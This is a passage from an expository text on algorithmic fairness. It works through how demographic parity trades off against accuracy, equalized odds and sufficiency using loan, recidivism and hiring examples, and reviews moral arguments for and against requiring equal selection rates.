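The proof assumes only that the decision and the outcome are both yes-or-no. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) studies the same conflict. According to Bargh and colleagues' summary of the result, any rule that satisfies parity must have a large error in at least one group when base rates differ. In the bank's case, one group must have an error rate of at least 10%.

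Hardt and colleagues argued in 2016 that demographic parity can make a predictor substantially less useful. They proposed equalized odds partly because a perfect predictor always satisfies it.

The 10% is the minimum total error under parity. Parity doesn't necessarily add that much error, because real predictors make errors anyway. Suppose the bank knew only each applicant's group. No rule would then be more accurate than rejecting everyone, which is wrong for 40% of applicants and satisfies parity. Parity would therefore not reduce this bank's accuracy, though it would reduce the accuracy of a bank with perfect foresight by 10 percentage points.

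### What separate cut-offs cost

Most lenders fall between these extremes. Suppose each applicant's score equals their chance of repaying, given everything the bank knows. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group A and between 0 and 0.6 in group B, so the average scores match the base rates of 50% and 30%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the most accurate rule lends to everyone with a score above 0.5. It approves 50% of group A and 16.7% of group B, which gives ratios of 1.5 and 0.5.

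To reach parity with as few errors as possible, the bank should still choose the people with the highest scores within each group. The best rule therefore has a separate cut-off for each group, t_A and t_B. Approving someone at a cut-off above 0.5 reduces the expected number of errors, and approving someone at a cut-off below 0.5 increases it. The best common selection rate is the one at which these effects cancel out:

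π_A (t_A − 0.5) + π_B (t_B − 0.5) = 0

The average of the cut-offs, weighted by group share, must therefore equal the single cut-off the bank would otherwise use. With the scores in the example, the cut-offs are 0.625 and 0.375, and the bank approves 37.5% of each group. The table also includes the best rule that closes half of the original gap in approval rates.

| | Cut-offs (A, B) | Approved (A, B) | Ratios (A, B) | Overall error rate |
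|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.5, 0.5 | 50%, 16.7% | 1.5, 0.5 | 26.7% |
| Half the gap | 0.5625, 0.4375 | 43.8%, 27.1% | 1.24, 0.76 | 27.2% |
| Parity | 0.625, 0.375 | 37.5%, 37.5% | 1, 1 | 28.8% |

Full parity adds about 2.1 percentage points to the error rate. Closing the first half of the gap adds 0.5 points and the second half adds 1.6, because the bank has to reverse increasingly clear-cut decisions as it moves further from its preferred cut-off.

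Parity also requires the bank to treat similar people differently. The bank rejects an applicant from group A with a 60% chance of repaying but lends to one from group B with a 40% chance. Moving from the single cut-off to parity means that 12.5% of group A lose a loan and 20.8% of group B gain one. This difference in treatment conflicts with individual fairness, the principle that people who are alike in relevant respects should receive similar decisions whatever their group.

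The bank could instead constrain a model's training or alter the data before training. According to *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), these methods cannot improve on the best trade-off that separate cut-offs achieve. That trade-off depends on the population, the fairness measure and how the decision-maker values each outcome, but not on the technique. In one of the paper's examples, training produced a model with group-specific cut-offs even though the model had no access to the protected attribute. Removing the attribute from the inputs therefore doesn't necessarily prevent different treatment.

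This result applies to cut-offs set on a person's true probability of success. If a bank's score is a poor estimate of that probability, retraining the model may work better than moving the cut-offs. *Classification* notes that constrained training can give the highest utility but needs access to the training process, whereas anyone with a finished score can adjust cut-offs.

*Fairness vs Performance* finds that, for some fairness measures, the best trade-offs include rules that prefer people who are less likely to succeed. Under demographic parity, a decision-maker who values success has no reason to do this, because replacing a selected person with someone from the same group who is more likely to succeed leaves the selection rates unchanged.

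*Classification* compares the options on US credit scores from 2003 for 174,047 people in four racial or ethnic groups. It assumes that a bad loan costs a lender six times what a good loan earns, so lending is worthwhile only if the chance of repayment is above 6/7, or about 86%. In the original analysis by Hardt and colleagues, a single cut-off for everyone was more profitable than equalized odds, which was more profitable than parity. Under parity, the false positive rate for Black borrowers was more than three times the rate for Asian borrowers. The analysis may overstate the loss of profit, because the researchers had only aggregate data and could move the cut-offs but not retrain the score.

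### The conflict with equalized odds

Equalized odds requires two rates to be the same in every group. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of people selected among those for whom the outcome is true. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share selected among those for whom it is false. A group's selection rate combines the two:

p_a = b_a TPR + (1 − b_a) FPR = FPR + b_a (TPR − FPR)

If both rates are the same in groups a and b, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

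p_a − p_b = (TPR − FPR)(b_a − b_b)

where b_b is the base rate of group b. Parity makes the left-hand side zero, so at least one factor on the right must be zero. Either the base rates are equal, or TPR = FPR, which means that the rule selects people for whom the outcome is true no more often than people for whom it is false.

In the loan example, a rule with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 approves 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 50% of group A and 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 38% of group B. The overall rate is 44%, so the ratios are 1.14 and 0.86. They are closer to one than the perfect predictor's 1.25 and 0.75 because the false positives dilute the difference in base rates. If the FPR were zero, the ratios would be 1.25 and 0.75 whatever the TPR. So when two rules both satisfy equalized odds, the less accurate one can have ratios closer to one.

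The proof requires both error rates to be equal across groups. Equal true positive rates alone, a weaker criterion called equality of opportunity, can hold alongside demographic parity. In the example with separate cut-offs, the bank approves 61% of the people in each group who would repay, but it approves 14% of those who would not repay in group A and 27% in group B.

The outcome must also have only two values. As *Classification* notes, the conflict need not arise with three or more. Suppose borrowers can default, repay late or repay on time, and a bank approves none of the first type, half of the second and all of the third, whatever their group:

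| | Would default | Would repay late | Would repay on time | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Group B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 50% |

The rule gives borrowers with the same outcome the same chance of approval in both groups, and the overall approval rates are also equal. It meets both criteria even though outcomes differ between the groups and the decisions are informative, but only because the numbers happen to balance.

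Bargh and colleagues proved the yes-or-no case in January 2026 and illustrated it with the hypothetical mortgage lender described earlier. A third of the experienced workers and 10% of the young workers would repay on time. The first and third rows below are the two rules from that earlier comparison:

| Rule | TPR (experienced, young) | FPR (experienced, young) | Selected (experienced, young) |
|---|---|---|---|
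| Equivalent to a lottery | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Equalized odds | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43.3%, 34% |
| Parity with equal TPR | 70%, 70% | 10%, 25.6% | 30%, 30% |
| Parity with equal FPR | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 35%, 35% |

Only the lottery satisfies all the criteria. Its false positive rate always equals its selection rate, so a lender who raised the selection rate to 70% would also preselect 70% of the people who would not repay.

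Bargh and colleagues conclude that an assessment based only on selection rates can mislead, because groups can have equal selection rates but unequal error rates, and vice versa. They criticise the Dutch assessment framework for recommending a comparison of selection rates without mentioning error rates, and advise investigators to find out whether base rates differ before interpreting the result. This can be hard, because investigators often choose demographic parity when they have no reliable record of outcomes.

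### The conflict with sufficiency

For a yes-or-no decision, let v₁ be the chance of the outcome among people selected and v₀ the chance among people rejected. Then

b_a = p_a v₁ + (1 − p_a) v₀ = v₀ + p_a (v₁ − v₀)

If v₁ and v₀ are the same in groups a and b, as sufficiency requires, then

b_a − b_b = (v₁ − v₀)(p_a − p_b)

Parity makes the right-hand side zero, so the base rates must be equal. Unlike the proof for equalized odds, this proof has no exception for uninformative decisions. A lottery satisfies parity, but the people it selects from each group repay at that group's base rate, so the lottery violates sufficiency if the base rates differ.

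The two equations also show that the gap in selection rates can't be larger than the gap in base rates under equalized odds, because TPR − FPR is at most one, and can't be smaller under sufficiency, because v₁ − v₀ is at most one. For example, if 80% of approved applicants and 20% of rejected applicants would repay in each group, the bank must approve 50% of group A and 16.7% of group B. That gap is 33.3 points, compared with 20 points for the base rates and 12 points under the earlier equalized-odds rule.

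The argument extends to a score S with any number of values. Write v(s) for the chance of the outcome among people with score s, which sufficiency requires to be the same in every group. Then

b_a = Σ v(s) P(S = s | A = a), summing over all scores s

If the score is independent of group, the probabilities on the right are the same for every group, so the base rates are too. If the outcome has more than two values, the same argument works for each value. The only assumption is that the outcome depends on the group.

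Calibration by group is the special case in which v(s) = s, so a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of repaying in every group. If base rates differ, a calibrated score must have a different average in each group, so it can't be independent of the group. But decisions based on such a score can still satisfy parity. The bank with separate cut-offs had calibrated scores and approved 37.5% of each group, but its decisions violated sufficiency, because 81% of the approved borrowers in group A would repay, compared with 49% of those in group B.

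*Classification* explains that ordinary training for accuracy often produces approximate calibration by group, provided the model can detect group membership. A standard model that predicted incomes from US census survey data was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for men and women. A developer who then makes the score independent of group therefore usually gives up calibration that the model already had.

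A weaker form of sufficiency, predictive parity, requires only v₁ to be equal. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, show that it can coexist with demographic parity. Since v₁ = TPR_a b_a / p_a, equal selection rates and equal values of v₁ imply

TPR_a / TPR_b = b_b / b_a

Suppose the bank approves 30% of each group, and 80% of those approved in each group would repay. It then approves 80% of the good borrowers in group B but only 48% of those in group A. Of the people rejected, 37% in group A and 9% in group B would have repaid. Garg and colleagues caution that such a rule has limited use when base rates are far apart, because it must reject many good candidates in the group with the higher base rate.

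### How far the criteria can improve together

The proofs concern exact criteria, but a decision-maker may be willing to satisfy several of them approximately. Hertweck and Räz, in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, measure each violation with mutual information, which is zero when two variables are independent:

- The parity gap is I(Ŷ; A), the information that the decision carries about the group.
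- The separation gap is I(Ŷ; A | Y), the average of the same quantity among people who share a true outcome. It is zero under equalized odds.
- The sufficiency gap is I(Y; A | Ŷ), the information that the outcome carries about the group among people who received the same decision.

Their formulas imply an exact relation between the three gaps, which Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, also use in a proof:

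parity gap + sufficiency gap = I(Y; A) + separation gap

Both sides equal the total information that the decision and the outcome together carry about the group. The term I(Y; A) measures how much base rates differ, and no decision rule can change it. In the loan example it is 0.021 nats, and the four rules discussed so far have these gaps, in thousandths of a nat:

| Rule | Parity gap | Separation gap | Sufficiency gap |
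|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 21.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equalized odds, with TPR 0.8 and FPR 0.2 | 7.3 | 0 | 13.7 |
| Sufficiency, with v₁ = 0.8 and v₀ = 0.2 | 64.7 | 43.7 | 0 |
| Parity with separate cut-offs | 0 | 8.0 | 29.0 |

In every row, the parity and sufficiency gaps add up to 21.0 plus the separation gap. The separation gap can't be negative, so the other two must add up to at least 21.0 and can't both be small. The parity and separation gaps can shrink together because no similar constraint applies to them.

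Hertweck and Räz tested which criteria improve together by training logistic regression models that each penalised the gap in one criterion. They used the Adult income data, the German credit data and records of criminal defendants in the United States. Penalising either the parity gap or the separation gap reduced both. Penalising the separation gap did not reliably improve sufficiency, and penalising the sufficiency gap improved separation only in the German credit data.

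Parity and separation improved together, but both penalties reduced accuracy by similar amounts, while the sufficiency penalty had little effect on it. This loss is expected from the proof for equalized odds, since a rule can approach both criteria by making its decisions less informative. An analyst should therefore check how much accuracy the model lost before treating a simultaneous improvement as progress. Hertweck and Räz also caution that it is unclear what a partly satisfied criterion means ethically.

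Benger and Ligett map the best combinations of separation and sufficiency that any predictor can achieve, and prove that the boundary is convex. If the features contain all the information that links the group to the outcome, a small relaxation of exact sufficiency can therefore allow a relatively large improvement in separation. They mention that the set of achievable combinations stays convex when the parity gap is included, so each further reduction of the same size in the parity gap loses at least as much information about the outcome as the one before. Accuracy follows the same pattern in the loan example, where closing the second half of the gap reduced accuracy three times as much as closing the first. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* proves a similar result for separation, and shows that randomly choosing between two fixed rules can get as close as desired to any point on the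 best trade-off.

Benger and Ligett also prove that if the features carry less information about the group than the outcome does, no predictor based on them can satisfy sufficiency. A developer who deletes the sensitive attribute can create this condition, making sufficiency impossible, and may still not achieve parity.

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) proposes to avoid the conflicts by transforming the data to represent an imagined world in which the protected attribute has no unfair influence, and judging predictions against outcomes in that world. The criteria can then agree because the outcome no longer depends on the group. The proofs still hold, but they assume unequal base rates, which the transformation removes. If a bank lent on this basis, real repayment rates would still differ between groups, and the conflicts would return if anyone measured the bank's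 errors against actual repayments. This leaves open whether the recorded outcome is a fair standard.

### Altering data on reoffending and income

Calmon and colleagues used two datasets to test their method of altering training data. The method limits the disparity between groups and the expected change to each person's record. Within those limits, it keeps the dataset as a whole as close as possible to the original.

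The method must limit changes to individual records because it could otherwise replace each person's record with one drawn at random from the whole population. The new data would satisfy parity and keep the same overall distribution, so the measured loss of utility would be zero, but a person's record would contain no information about that person.

One dataset contained about 5,000 records of US defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had published for its investigation of the COMPAS tool. The researchers altered the records of who reoffended, not the tool's scores. They divided people into four groups by race and gender and applied the constraint to the group-to-group ratio for every pair.

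With a strict limit on individual changes, no solution existed at a tolerance of around 0.2. Above 0.59, the original data already satisfied the constraint. Between these values, the cost rose smoothly as the tolerance became stricter. When the researchers doubled the permitted change to individual records, they could reach a tolerance of 0.1:

| Group | Reoffended, original data | Reoffended, altered data |
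|---|---|---|
| African-American women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| African-American men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |

The ratio of the highest rate to the lowest fell from 1.62 to 1.10. (The original ratio implies that the constraint stops having an effect at 0.62, slightly above the reported 0.59.) Nearly all the change was for African-American men, because the method could bring the rates together only by lowering the high ones. The researchers had heavily penalised any change from "did not reoffend" to "reoffended".

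The reoffending rate for African-American men fell by 18.9 percentage points in the altered data, so the altered outcome must differ from the recorded one for at least 18.9% of them, equivalent to almost a third of those who had reoffended. The minimum is 2.6% for white men and zero for women. If the original records are correct, a model that reproduced the altered outcomes perfectly would underestimate the reoffending rate among African-American men by 18.9 percentage points. Calmon and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of models trained on the altered data, and left that to future work.

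The method also changed people's features. Among young African-American men who had reoffended, the most common change was to record that they had not, and the second most common was to move them into the middle age category. The reoffending rate rose among middle-aged white men with one to three earlier offences, probably because the method had moved younger reoffenders into that category.

For the Adult income data, the researchers again used four groups, but compared each group's rate with the overall rate in the original data and set the tolerance at 0.15. About a quarter of the people in this dataset have high incomes, so each group's rate had to be between roughly 21% and 29%. This tolerance allows a group-to-group ratio below four-fifths, since two groups at opposite ends of the range would have a ratio of 0.85 / 1.15 = 0.74.

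The altered data contained more women with high incomes, especially educated older women and younger women with only eight years of education. High-income rates for men fell, but by much less. Women make up only about a third of the dataset, so a large increase in their rate and a smaller decrease in men's can leave the overall rate almost unchanged. Rates for racial minorities rose less than rates for women, which Calmon and colleagues attribute partly to the mix of men and women among minorities.

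The constraint applied only to whole groups. Among people of the same age and education, rates could change by more than 15%, and a large disparity could remain after the alteration.

The method also alters the features of new people, partly at random, so two people from the same group with identical records can end up with different features. The version with the simplest guarantees lets the final model use race and gender, which the researchers acknowledge may count as disparate treatment. Withholding those attributes from the model makes the best alteration harder to compute, and one way of simplifying the problem may leave it without a solution.

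### The drift towards the majority

Demographic parity requires groups to have the same selection rate but does not set that rate, so a method that also maximises accuracy will choose the rate that does so. In *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024) found that when one group dominates the training data, learning with a parity constraint can bias predictions towards that group's outcomes.

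The minimum-error argument shows why. Suppose the bank has perfect foresight, but group A now makes up 80% of the applicants. With a common selection rate of c, the lowest possible overall error rate is

0.8 |c − 0.5| + 0.2 |c − 0.3|

The overall error rate is 4% at c = 0.5 and 16% at c = 0.3, so 0.5 is the best choice. The bank keeps the majority's rate and makes all its errors in the minority. It lends to 50% of group B although only 30% would repay, so two in five of those loans are not repaid. If group B were the 80% majority, the best common rate would be 30%, and the bank would reject two in five of the good borrowers in group A. The minority can thus receive too many loans when its base rate is lower than the majority's, or too few when it is higher.

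The drift is only partial when predictions are imperfect. The weighted average of the cut-offs must still be 0.5, so the smaller group's cut-off has to move further. With the same distributions of scores as before, the most accurate rules that satisfy parity are:

| Group A's share of applicants | Group A's cut-off | Group B's cut-off | Approved in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.33 | 45.7% |
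| 50% | 0.625 | 0.375 | 37.5% |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.44 | 26.5% |

Without the parity constraint, the bank would approve 50% of group A and 16.7% of group B, whatever their shares. In the first row, the constraint adds 0.2 percentage points to group A's error rate and 5.0 points to group B's.

The bank could weight both groups equally when it chooses the cut-offs, and would then arrive at the rule in the second row whatever the groups' sizes. With group A at 80% of the applicants, parity would then add 1.6 points to group A's error rate and 2.6 points to group B's. The overall error rate would rise by 1.8 points instead of 1.2, because more of the errors would fall on the larger group.

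The COMPAS experiment avoided this kind of drift by heavily penalizing recording that someone had reoffended when they had not. That penalty, not the sizes of the groups, pushed the rates down. The ratio to the overall rate equals one for both groups in every row of the table, so it can't distinguish between these rules. To detect the drift, an auditor has to compare the common selection rate with each group's base rate, or with the rate the group would have without the constraint.

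## Arguments for and against requiring equal rates

When base rates differ, demographic parity can reduce accuracy and conflicts with other fairness criteria. Anyone who requires it therefore needs a moral reason for equal rates. Foulds and Pan note in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* that few researchers have explicitly defended the criterion, although many use it.

### Equal claims

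One argument for requiring equal rates is that all groups have an equal claim to whatever the rule distributes, so each group should receive a share in proportion to its size. Foulds and Pan illustrate the appeal of equality with the example of a parent who has one toy and two similarly behaved children. Letting the children take turns seems fairer than giving the toy to the one who behaved slightly better.

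Applicants can't take turns at a job, so if they all have an equal claim to it, the fair procedure is a lottery. A lottery satisfies parity on average, but few employers would accept one because it ignores qualifications. If some applicants have stronger claims because of need or merit, the fairness argument supports parity only if strong claims are equally common in every group. People who disagree about parity often disagree about whether they are.

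Some philosophers think it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one is riskier. For this reason, Eva's "base rate tracking", which *Algorithmic Fairness* describes, requires each group's average risk score to mirror its base rate. Airport screening is a counterexample, because many people think it is fair to scan every passenger's bag even though passengers pose different risks. But an airport can scan every bag, so the example doesn't show how to choose passengers fairly when staff can search only one in ten.

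In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) denies that groups have basic claims. Employers hire individuals, and Hinsch finds it puzzling that a group could be treated unfairly when none of its members has been. On this view, a fair procedure needs equal predictive values in every group. This requirement, a form of sufficiency, conflicts with parity when base rates differ.

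Hinsch still defends proportional representation in some settings, as a matter of distributive justice. Senior managers and political leaders make decisions that affect everyone, and people's interests tend to follow demographic lines. Hinsch argues that each person therefore has a claim that the groups they belong to get a fair opportunity to advance their members' interests.

The argument for proportional representation applies to positions of power, not to loans or most jobs. It also compares the people selected with all citizens, while demographic parity compares them with the applicants. If group B makes up 30% of citizens but 20% of the applicants for senior posts, proportional representation requires selecting its applicants at 1.5 times the overall rate.

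### Unjust causes and biased measurement

Another argument accepts that groups differ in measured qualifications but denies that the differences should count. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, separate the points at which a difference can arise. In their hiring example, a company wants good salespeople:

| Stage | Example | How a gap can arise before the next stage |
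|---|---|---|
| Potential at birth | A disposition to be outgoing | "Life's bias": one group has less money, so its members take odd jobs instead of unpaid internships |
| Abilities when applying | Skill at selling | Measurement bias: CVs or tests understate one group's skill |
| Measurements | CV, test scores, interview | Direct discrimination |
| Decision | Hired or rejected | |

From earlier work by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, they extract the rule that a decision-maker should use parity if and only if the groups have equal abilities and there is measurement bias. This rule ignores injustice earlier in life. Hertweck and colleagues therefore consider a broader one:

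use parity ⇔ equal potential and (measurement bias or unjust life's bias)

The argument for treating measurement bias and life's bias alike is that the people they affect are responsible for neither. Suppose women have worse repayment records than men. This may be because lenders were more lenient when men paid late, which is measurement bias. Or it may be because women are more likely to be single parents, which makes repayment harder. That is life's bias. In both cases, a woman faces a disadvantage she did not choose.

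The word "unjust" matters because theories of justice disagree about which inequalities are wrong, so two auditors who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether to require parity. Luck egalitarians object to all inequalities for which people are not responsible. John Rawls accepted some inequalities that reflect natural talent, provided that social class at birth does not influence them and that institutions give the least advantaged the best prospects possible. Some philosophers also think parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if this gives the children an advantage and is more common in some cultures.

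The broader rule can also require a larger correction than the measurement bias warrants. Suppose that a test rates 50% of group A and 30% of group B as qualified, but an accurate test would put group B at 40%. Correcting the test would leave selection rates of 50% and 40%. If the groups have equal potential and the remaining 10-point gap has a just cause, the rule still requires equal rates because the test was biased. The narrower rule avoids this result because it requires parity only when the groups have equal abilities.

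Past injustice alone doesn't settle what a particular decision-maker should do about it. Foulds and Pan recall President Lyndon Johnson's comparison with a hundred-yard race in which one runner has shackled legs. When the judges stop the race, that runner is forty yards behind, and removing the shackles would not make the rest of the race fair. The comparison assumes that moving the runner forward makes up for the ground lost to the shackles. A job can compensate in a similar way because it provides income and experience, but a loan does not replace the missing income of someone who earns too little to repay it.

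### Two counterexamples to the broader rule

Hertweck and colleagues reject the broader rule as a universal principle. In their first counterexample, the groups have equal potential and life's bias is unjust, yet parity would be wrong. A painful disease that shortens life develops before birth, and pollution makes it more likely. Discrimination has forced many mothers in the "green" group to live near chemical factories, so their children develop the disease more often than children in the "orange" group. A therapy during pregnancy prevents the disease but causes monthly migraines, and a test predicts perfectly who needs it.

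Suppose that out of 1,000 pregnancies in each group, 20 green and 5 orange children would develop a disease. A perfect test would select exactly those 25, giving ratios of 1.6 for the green group and 0.4 for the orange group, whereas parity requires both ratios to be 1.

| | Green, treated | Orange, treated | Ill children left untreated | Healthy children treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
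| Parity at the lower rate | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Parity at the higher rate | 20 | 20 | 0 | 15 |

Parity harms 15 children and helps nobody. Hertweck and colleagues object that the perfect test gives each person the decision that is best for them, so no one has a complaint that could count in favour of parity. They stress that this objection does not depend on the total harm.

The second counterexample supports parity where there was no earlier injustice. After a flood, rescue drones save far more people per flight in a crowded city than in the suburbs. The orange group mostly lives in the city and the green group in the suburbs, because both have a mild and innocent preference for neighbours like themselves. A system that maximises lives saved gives orange people perhaps ten times the chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone equally deserves rescue, so the difference is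 unfair even though nobody caused it unjustly.

Hertweck and colleagues consider this example less robust than the first, and exact parity could greatly reduce the number of people saved. If a flight saves ten people in the city or one in the suburbs, eleven flights to the city save 110 people. With equal numbers of people in each area, parity requires one flight to the city and ten to the suburbs, which saves 20. They accept that the best policy lies somewhere between these two extremes. The example therefore supports giving some weight to equal rates, but not requiring them however many fewer people are saved.

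In a later summary, *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, Hertweck and Heitz suggest that enforcing parity might make sense if unjust circumstances cause the differences in people's features and the intervention does not harm the group that is already worse off. These conditions rule out leaving 15 green children untreated, but they permit treating 15 healthy orange children. A stronger condition would also require that the intervention not harm anyone without helping someone else. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) moves in this direction by adding the usefulness of the predicted outcomes to the framework.

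### Missing outcomes and the burden of proof

A third argument for parity is that the true outcome is often unknown, or known only for the people selected. Bargh and colleagues discuss the second case, called selective labelling, in profiling that chooses people for detailed investigation.

Investigating one group more often can make it appear to offend more, which can then be used to justify the higher rate. Suppose that 5% of people break the rules in each of two groups of 1,000, and that a tax office randomly investigates 100 people from group A and 200 from group B. It finds 5 offenders in group A and 10 in group B. If it divides these numbers by the size of each group, group B appears twice as likely to offend, and the office may keep investigating it at twice the rate. Investigating both groups at the same rate prevents this, because the office would then find about as many offenders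 in each.

But equal random investigation would also reveal a real difference between the groups. If 10% of group B and 5% of group A broke the rules, investigating 100 people from each group would find about 10 offenders in B and 5 in A. The argument therefore weakens as the office gathers reliable evidence. It also shows only that the available records can't justify unequal rates, not that equal rates are fair in themselves.

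Foulds and Pan ask what to do when nobody knows whether a disparity is just. They argue that wrongly removing a just disparity harms the advantaged group, while wrongly leaving an unjust one harms the disadvantaged group, which is less able to bear it. If q is the probability that the disparity is unjust, and H_D and H_A are the harms to the disadvantaged and advantaged groups from these mistakes, the reasoning favours parity when

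q H_D > (1 − q) H_A

If H_D is twice H_A, parity is the better choice whenever q is above one third. Foulds and Pan add that the intervention should reduce accuracy only slightly and that no other remedy should suit the case better. The inequality assumes that a mistaken intervention harms only the advantaged group. If parity can also harm the disadvantaged group, that harm must be added to the right-hand side, which raises the q above which parity is the better choice.

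### Ruling out the perfect predictor

In a 2016 blog post, Moritz Hardt argued against treating demographic parity as a general measure of fairness, though he allowed that it is reasonable for some applications. Foulds and Pan quote his conclusion that any paper treating it as a general measure is "fundamentally flawed". Also in 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro objected that parity makes a predictor less useful and permits careful selection in one group alongside random selection in another.

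The first objection is strongest for a perfect predictor, which violates parity whenever base rates differ. But this makes parity unfair only if the recorded outcome is a proper basis for the decision and the difference in base rates is acceptable. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives an example that plausibly meets both conditions, in which a model that predicts physical strength becomes useless if it must predict the same strength for men and women.

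A perfect predictor reproduces any discrimination in the outcome it predicts. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, St George's medical school in London developed a program to screen applicants. Its developers adjusted it until its scores had a correlation of more than 90% with those of the selection panel. Because the program imitated the panel, it reduced the chance of an interview for women and members of racial minorities.

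Even an accurate record of the right outcome may not settle who should be selected. Foulds and Pan separate the statistical task of predicting who will repay a loan from the economic task of deciding who should get one. A lender can accept some losses for the sake of equality, just as it accepts some for the sake of growth. The objection therefore holds when the outcome should decide the case, as with the prenatal therapy, but it doesn't show that every departure from an accurate prediction is unfair.

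### Careful selection in only one group

*Classification* develops the second objection with a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses carefully only in one. Suppose that each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 would do the job well, and that the company hires 100 from each:

| | Hired | Do the job well | Share of good applicants hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, careful selection | 100 | 90 | 22.5% |
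| Group B, random selection | 100 | 40 | 10% |

The groups have equal selection rates and equal ability, but a manager who looks only at the people hired sees a success rate of 90% in group A and 40% in group B, and may conclude that group B is less capable. Dwork and colleagues warned that someone could create this gap deliberately to justify later discrimination. The gap can also arise without malice, if a company has mostly hired from group A and so knows more about how to judge its members.

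*Classification* compares this with the glass cliff, a pattern described by Michelle Ryan and Alexander Haslam in 2005 and studied further by Alison Cook and Christy Glass in 2014. Struggling firms are more likely to appoint women and people of color as chief executives. If the firm then performs badly, a White man is likely to replace them. Unlike in careless hiring, the appointee may be excellent, but the position is worse. Selection rates don't reflect this either, because every appointment counts as the same favourable decision.

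Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examined the arguments that Dwork and colleagues and Hardt and colleagues made against parity. Räz found the case against it "rather weak" and argued that parity plays a distinctive role in fairness.

The careless-selection argument is a weak reason not to require parity. It shows that equal rates are not enough, but a company can satisfy parity and also choose carefully in both groups. When base rates are equal, as in the table, it can also hire the same share of each group's good applicants. Foulds and Pan similarly reply that no single measure can detect every kind of bad behaviour, so developers should check for other kinds and add further constraints.

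This reply works less well when the company lacks the information to judge group B. The company then has to collect better data, choose less carefully in group A, or accept the difference in success rates for a time. A parity requirement with a deadline but no budget for better data could produce the record that *Classification* describes.

### Benefits that can harm

Arguments for parity usually assume that selection is good for the person selected. A loan helps a borrower who repays it, but one who defaults can end up with debts and a damaged credit record. Hertweck and colleagues add the examples of a student admitted to a university that is too demanding for them and a person released on parole who reoffends and returns to prison with a worse record.

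Whether extra loans help borrowers depends on their own gains and losses, which may differ from the bank's. If a borrower gains g from a loan they repay and loses l from one they default on, the loan helps on average when the chance of repayment is above l / (g + l). In the earlier example with separate cut-offs, the bank achieved parity by also lending to people in group B whose chances of repaying were between 37.5% and 50%.

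| Cost of a default to the borrower | Chance of repayment needed | Effect on the additional borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Half the gain from a repaid loan | 33% | All gain on average |
| Twice the gain from a repaid loan | 67% | All lose on average |

The same requirement could therefore help or harm the disadvantaged group, depending on the terms of the loan. A lender that forgave part of a failed loan, or offered smaller loans, could move borrowers from the second row towards the first. The objection applies wherever selection can leave people worse off, but it is an objection to offering that benefit on those terms.

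When selection imposes a burden, such as detention, parity can harm some people without making anyone better off. Foulds and Pan describe a satirical paper about an algorithm that chooses older people to turn into food. The algorithm mostly chooses white men, and a fairness intervention corrects this by choosing more women, transgender people and non-binary people. Equal rates don't make the practice acceptable, and the intervention harms groups that were already vulnerable.

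### What each ratio expresses

A ratio of 0.73 means that a decision rule selects members of a group at 73% of the overall rate, but calling the rule biased also implies that someone should change it. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* argues that demands for such changes need a public justification, and objects to imposing egalitarian accounts of bias on people who reject them. An auditor can report the ratio without settling that dispute, but choosing which ratio to report already favours some moral concerns over others.

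The ratio to the overall rate, R_a, measures proportional representation. If the number of places is fixed, parity would give every group the overall rate, so R_a is also a group member's present chance of selection divided by their chance under parity.

Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the best-treated group measures disadvantage relative to the most favoured people. The result can differ greatly from the ratio to the overall rate when the favoured group is small. Suppose that 1% of applicants come from an elite school and have a selection rate of 90%, while everyone else has a rate of 30%. The overall rate is 30.6%, so the ratio for everyone else is about 0.98 relative to the overall rate and 0.33 relative to the elite school's rate.

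| Comparison for everyone else | Ratio | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| With the overall rate | 0.98 | Sharing the places equally would raise their chance by only 0.6 points |
| With the elite school | 0.33 | Their chance is a third of the favoured group's |

The first figure is more relevant to someone concerned about how many opportunities the other applicants have lost, while someone who objects to privilege will prefer the second, because a small group's privilege can be unjust even if it takes few places from others. The first figure can also understate a widely shared complaint, because a large group's ratio stays close to one even when the group is at a serious disadvantage.

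Neither ratio accounts for need or merit. If one group has a stronger claim to a benefit, a ratio of one can be a sign of unfairness.

### Showing a job advertisement

The premises for parity fit job advertisements unusually well. *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a study by Lambrecht and Tucker of an advertisement for careers in science and technology. The advertisers intended it to reach men and women equally, but more men saw it. Lambrecht and Tucker attributed this to other advertisers having paid more for women's attention. The legal scholar Pauline Kim considers such differences in access to opportunities unfair and argues that the law should address them.

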